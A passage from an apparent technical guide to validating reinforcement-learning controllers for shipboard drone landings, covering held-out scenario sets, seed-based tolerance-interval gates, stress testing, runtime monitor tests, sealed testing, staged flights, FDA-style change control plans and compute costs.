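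A scenario is one combination of wind, deck motion, sensor errors and starting position. The team chooses the settings using tuning scenarios and compares trained policies using selection scenarios. An independent group keeps a third set, the test scenarios, and does not show them to the developers. If the scenarios include recordings of real wind or deck motion, each recording goes into only one of the three sets, so that no test scenario is a near copy of one the developers have used.

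In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a similar separation for medical devices that use machine learning. The FDA distinguishes training data, tuning data (for comparing a small number of trained models) and test data, which should generally come from different sites. For the drone, a different site would be a different ship.

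Training seeds need the same separation, and two papers show how to do it. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared ways of using an existing controller to help an agent learn. For each method and task, they tried 30 settings with 20 seeds each and reran the best five with 50 seeds. They then trained with the winning setting on 100 new seeds, or 50 for one of the four tasks. Pham and Dam (2026), in *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, studied planning in small simulated worlds, where runs take little compute. They tuned with 200 trials on 30 seeds and used at least 1,000 other seeds for their main experiments.

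A safety team could copy the seed plan of Berthelot and colleagues, but not their score, the interquartile mean, because it can hide a minority of failed runs. In one of their tasks, flying a simulated aircraft along a circle, the aircraft crashed early in some runs.

### Fixing the settings

For each policy, the team tries 50 settings with five seeds each, then retrains the best five settings with 20 new seeds each. This takes 350 runs per policy. The team tests every run on 200 tuning scenarios and picks the setting whose worst run crashed least often. The landing policy trains from starting states across the whole permitted range of handovers, so the team can train both policies in parallel.

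The search stops after 50 settings. If each of the best five produced at least one policy that never learned its task, the team changes the reward or the network.

### Gating on the worst runs

The team now trains each policy 59 times, each time with a fresh seed, and tests every run on 1,000 selection scenarios. The training procedure passes if the worst run crashes in no more than 1% of them. This limit is much looser than 1 in 10,000 because the pair of policies that flies will get its own test. This check is meant to detect a training procedure that sometimes produces a bad policy.

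The gate is a one-sided *tolerance interval*, a range that contains at least a stated share of all possible runs with a stated confidence. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends tolerance intervals when the behavior of each agent matters, not only the average. A confidence interval for the mean keeps shrinking as the team adds runs, while a tolerance interval approaches the true spread of the runs.

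Only bad runs matter for safety, so the worst observed run serves as the limit. With 59 runs, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all runs would be no worse than this limit, by the same calculation as for 59 successful runs.

Suppose the 59 landing policies crash in 0.2% of scenarios on average, and the worst crashes in 0.9%. The team can then claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs would crash in no more than 0.9% of the same scenarios. A confidence interval for the mean might be 0.15% to 0.25%, but it would not show how high the next run's crash rate could be.

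Ten runs would be too few. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which about 5% of DQN's runs on a small navigation task went very badly. At that rate, ten runs would include no such failures about 60% of the time. Tanaka and Mahmood consider tolerance intervals rigorous but harder to interpret than plain percentiles. For a pass-or-fail gate, the rigor is worth the difficulty, because the worst of 20 runs, used as an estimate of the 5th percentile, is better than the true 5th percentile 36% of the time.

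Nuclear engineers use the same rule, known as Wilks' formula, for computer simulations of reactor safety. It can be overcautious, as Hallee and Metzroth (2017) show in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*. For a standard normal distribution, the formula with 59 runs gave a limit of 2.31, while the true 95th percentile is 1.645.

The drone's gate has this drawback too. If only 1% of training runs are bad, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 59 will be bad, and the team will reject a procedure whose rate of bad runs is a fifth of what it allows. The team can instead train 93 times and gate on the second-worst run, which lowers the chance of a false rejection to 24%. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, discusses when to use a higher-ranked run. The team must choose between the two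 plans before training starts.

If the procedure fails the gate, the team changes it and tries again with new seeds, up to a total of three attempts. A procedure with 5% bad runs has about a 5% chance of passing a single attempt but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three, so the team must report every attempt in the safety case.

### Changing the settings slightly

The team picks the three settings that mattered most in the search, perhaps the learning rate, the discount factor and the weight of the crash penalty. It moves each one up or down by a small amount, such as 20% for the learning rate. Because settings interact, it tests all eight combinations of these changes. With ten seeds each, this takes 80 runs per policy.

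The procedure fails if any combination produces two or more bad runs out of ten. If 30% of runs are bad at one combination, this rule detects it 85% of the time. If 1% of runs are bad at every combination, each policy has about a 3% chance of a false alarm. A failure indicates a risk in future retraining rather than a fault in the frozen policies.

### Choosing a pair and testing the handover

The team takes the five best approach policies and the five best landing policies from the 59 runs of each, and flies each of the 25 possible pairs through 2,000 complete landings in selection scenarios. A good pair will probably have no crashes in 2,000 landings, so the team breaks ties by touchdown speed and tilt. It then freezes the winning pair and records a checksum.

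Next, the team flies the chosen approach policy 30,000 times in new scenarios and saves the complete simulator state at each handover, including wind and deck motion. It picks the 3,000 hardest handovers, judged by speed, distance from the intended point and deck motion, and runs one landing from each. If none crashes, the crash rate in this hardest tenth is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, so these handovers add less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. If any crashes, the team repairs the landing policy or narrows the permitted range of handovers.

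### Searching for failures and testing the monitor

The team runs adaptive stress testing for 200,000 simulated flights, split into ten searches with different starting points because a single search can get stuck. It stops there even if it has found no failures. It then uses importance sampling to estimate the frequency of each kind of failure found. Any kind more frequent than 1 in 100,000 requires a repair or a narrower operating domain. The team also adds up the estimated frequencies of the rarer kinds, because ten of them could together reach the overall limit of 1 in 10,000.

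A good policy rarely triggers the monitor, so the team degrades the landing policy in four ways. It delays the camera input, adds noise to the commands, swaps in an early version of the policy from the same training run, and swaps in the worst of the 59 landing policies. Each test continues until the monitor has intervened 300 times. If every intervention succeeds, the monitor's failure rate is below 1% for that kind of degradation. If any intervention fails, the team stops the test and redesigns the monitor or its backup controller.

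### The sealed test

The independent group runs the test scenarios last, because any repair after an earlier step creates a new controller that would need a new test. The group flies 30,000 complete landings with the monitor switched on, and ends the test if there is a crash. If all 30,000 landings finish without one, the result supports a crash rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

A good controller can still fail this test. If its true crash rate is 1 in 50,000, it has only a 55% chance of completing 30,000 landings without a crash. A longer test of 63,000 landings that allows two crashes supports the same claim, and the same controller would pass it 87% of the time. As with the training gate, the group must choose the plan in advance. If it wants to allow a second attempt with a repaired controller, each attempt needs about 36,900 landings without a crash to keep the overall confidence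 at 95%.

### Real operation in stages

The team then moves to real landings, which it extends gradually.

| Stage | Conditions | Landings | Crash rate supported if there are no crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rig | Moving platform on land, with a safety pilot | 30 | below 10% |
| Calm sea | Wind up to 5 m/s, nobody on deck | 300 | below 1% |
| Full range | Wind up to 10 m/s, nobody on deck | 3,000 | below 0.1% |

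A crash stops the flights until the team has explained it and repeated the affected tests. The monitor's interventions can give an earlier warning. If the simulator predicts one intervention per 100 landings in calm seas, the team should expect about three in that stage. Nine or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the team would stop and look for an error in the simulator.

Even after 3,330 successful landings, a fleet of 20 drones that each land five times a day would need about nine more months to reach 30,000. Until then, the claim of 1 in 10,000 depends partly on the simulator, which is a good reason to keep people off the deck.

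### What a change invalidates

The team will eventually want to change something. The table shows which evidence it can keep.

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to gather again |
|---|---|---|
| New seed for both policies | Settings search, 59-run gate, tests of slightly changed settings | All tests of the frozen pair, then staged flights |
| New setting | Flight data that check the simulator | 59-run gate, tests of slightly changed settings, all tests of the new pair, staged flights |
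| Corrected simulator, same frozen policies | Real landings | All simulated tests of the pair, and any proof that used the old model |
| Corrected simulator, retrained policies | Flight data that check the simulator | Everything from the settings search onwards |
| New approach policy only | The landing policy's 59-run gate | Handover test, failure search, monitor tests, sealed test, staged flights |
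| New landing policy only | The approach policy's record up to the handover | Landings from saved handovers, failure search, monitor tests, sealed test, staged flights |

If the team trains with a new seed, the 59-run gate gives good reason to expect a usable policy, but it does not show that this policy crashes in fewer than 1 in 10,000 landings. If the team changes a setting, it is encouraging if the new value lies within the range of small changes already tested, but those tests used only ten seeds per combination and cannot replace the 59-run gate.

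If only the approach policy changes, the team has to test the landing policy from the new handovers, unless a contract already covers every permitted handover. If only the landing policy changes, the team can reuse the saved handovers, because the policy that produced them is the same. The team still has to check what happens after an aborted landing, since the approach policy may then start from unfamiliar states.

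Correcting the simulator does not change the aircraft, so the drones could keep flying while the team repeats the simulated tests, unless the correction reveals a new danger. The team should try this before retraining because it takes much less work.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

FDA's rules for medical devices offer a model for managing such changes. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The plan describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

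The plan must set acceptance criteria in advance. If a retrained model misses them, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, and how it will limit what developers learn about test data that it reuses.

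The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original prevents small declines from accumulating. If each update were compared only with the previous version and could be up to 10% worse, ten updates could all pass and still raise the crash rate to 2.6 times its original value.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. In one scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

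A similar plan for the drone might allow the team to retrain the landing policy on new recordings of deck motion, with the same settings and kinds of ship. The new pair would have to pass the handover test, the failure search, the monitor tests and a new sealed test. Crashes are too rare to compare versions by crash count, so the team would also set limits on touchdown speed and tilt relative to the original pair. A new type of ship or a heavier payload would need separate approval.

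The FDA's guidance is non-binding and does not apply to aircraft. Even in medicine, experience with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) is limited. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined AI-enabled devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers do not use PCCPs.

### What the programme costs

The estimates below assume that a complete flight lasts one minute, with 50 seconds for the approach and 10 for the landing. They also assume that a degraded policy triggers the monitor once in ten flights.

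| Step | Training runs | Simulated hours of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Settings search | 700 | 1,170 |
| Fresh seeds | 118 | 980 |
| Slightly changed settings | 160 | 1,330 |
| Choice of a pair | 0 | 830 |
| Handover test | 0 | 430 |
| Failure search | 0 | 3,330 |
| Monitor tests | 0 | 200 |
| Sealed test | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 978 | about 8,800 |

Training takes far more flight time than testing. If each run takes 100 million steps, as it did for Angelis and colleagues' drone, and the policy acts 30 times a second, one run covers about 930 hours of simulated flight. The 978 runs together cover about 900,000 hours, roughly 100 times as many as all the tests.

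The computing time depends on the simulator. If it runs 100 times slower than the arm simulation of Tomilin and colleagues, a training run takes about 4.3 hours on one GPU, and the whole programme needs about 4,200 GPU-hours for training, or nine days on 20 GPUs. Failed and preliminary runs add to this. Berthelot and colleagues itemised about 730 GPU-hours for their experiments and estimated that the full project took 1.5 to 2 times as much. The same factor would raise the drone's training total to between 6,300 and 8,400 GPU-hours.

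### If the team cannot afford it

With a fast simulator, a small company could do the computing by renting 20 GPUs for a few weeks. If a single training run takes a week, the programme may be out of reach for many developers, because 978 runs would occupy one GPU for almost 19 years. The real landings may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. At ten minutes each, including preparation, 3,330 landings take 555 hours at sea or on a rig.

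There are cheaper substitutes, but each one gives something up.

| Substitute | Saving | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fresh seeds per policy instead of 59 | 78 runs | The gate supports only 86% good runs instead of 95% |
| No tests of slightly changed settings | 160 runs | Warning that a later retraining may fail |
| Published default settings instead of a search | 700 runs | Some performance, and knowledge of which settings matter |
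| A conventional controller for the landing | 489 runs | Landings in deck motion that this controller cannot handle |
| Importance sampling instead of 30,000 random flights | Most of the sealed test | Protection against failures that nobody expected |
| A limit of 1 in 1,000 crashes | 90% of the sealed test | Uses in which a crash could hurt someone |

The sealed test should be the last test to cut, because it supplies the main evidence for the required crash rate and accounts for less than 0.1% of the simulated hours. A team that plans never to retrain could instead skip the 59-run gate and the tests of slightly changed settings. It would train a few policies of each kind, choose the best pair and put that pair through all the later tests. The claim about the frozen pair would be just as strong, but if the failure search or a real landing exposed a fault that only retraining could fix, the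 team would not know how likely its training procedure was to produce another good policy.
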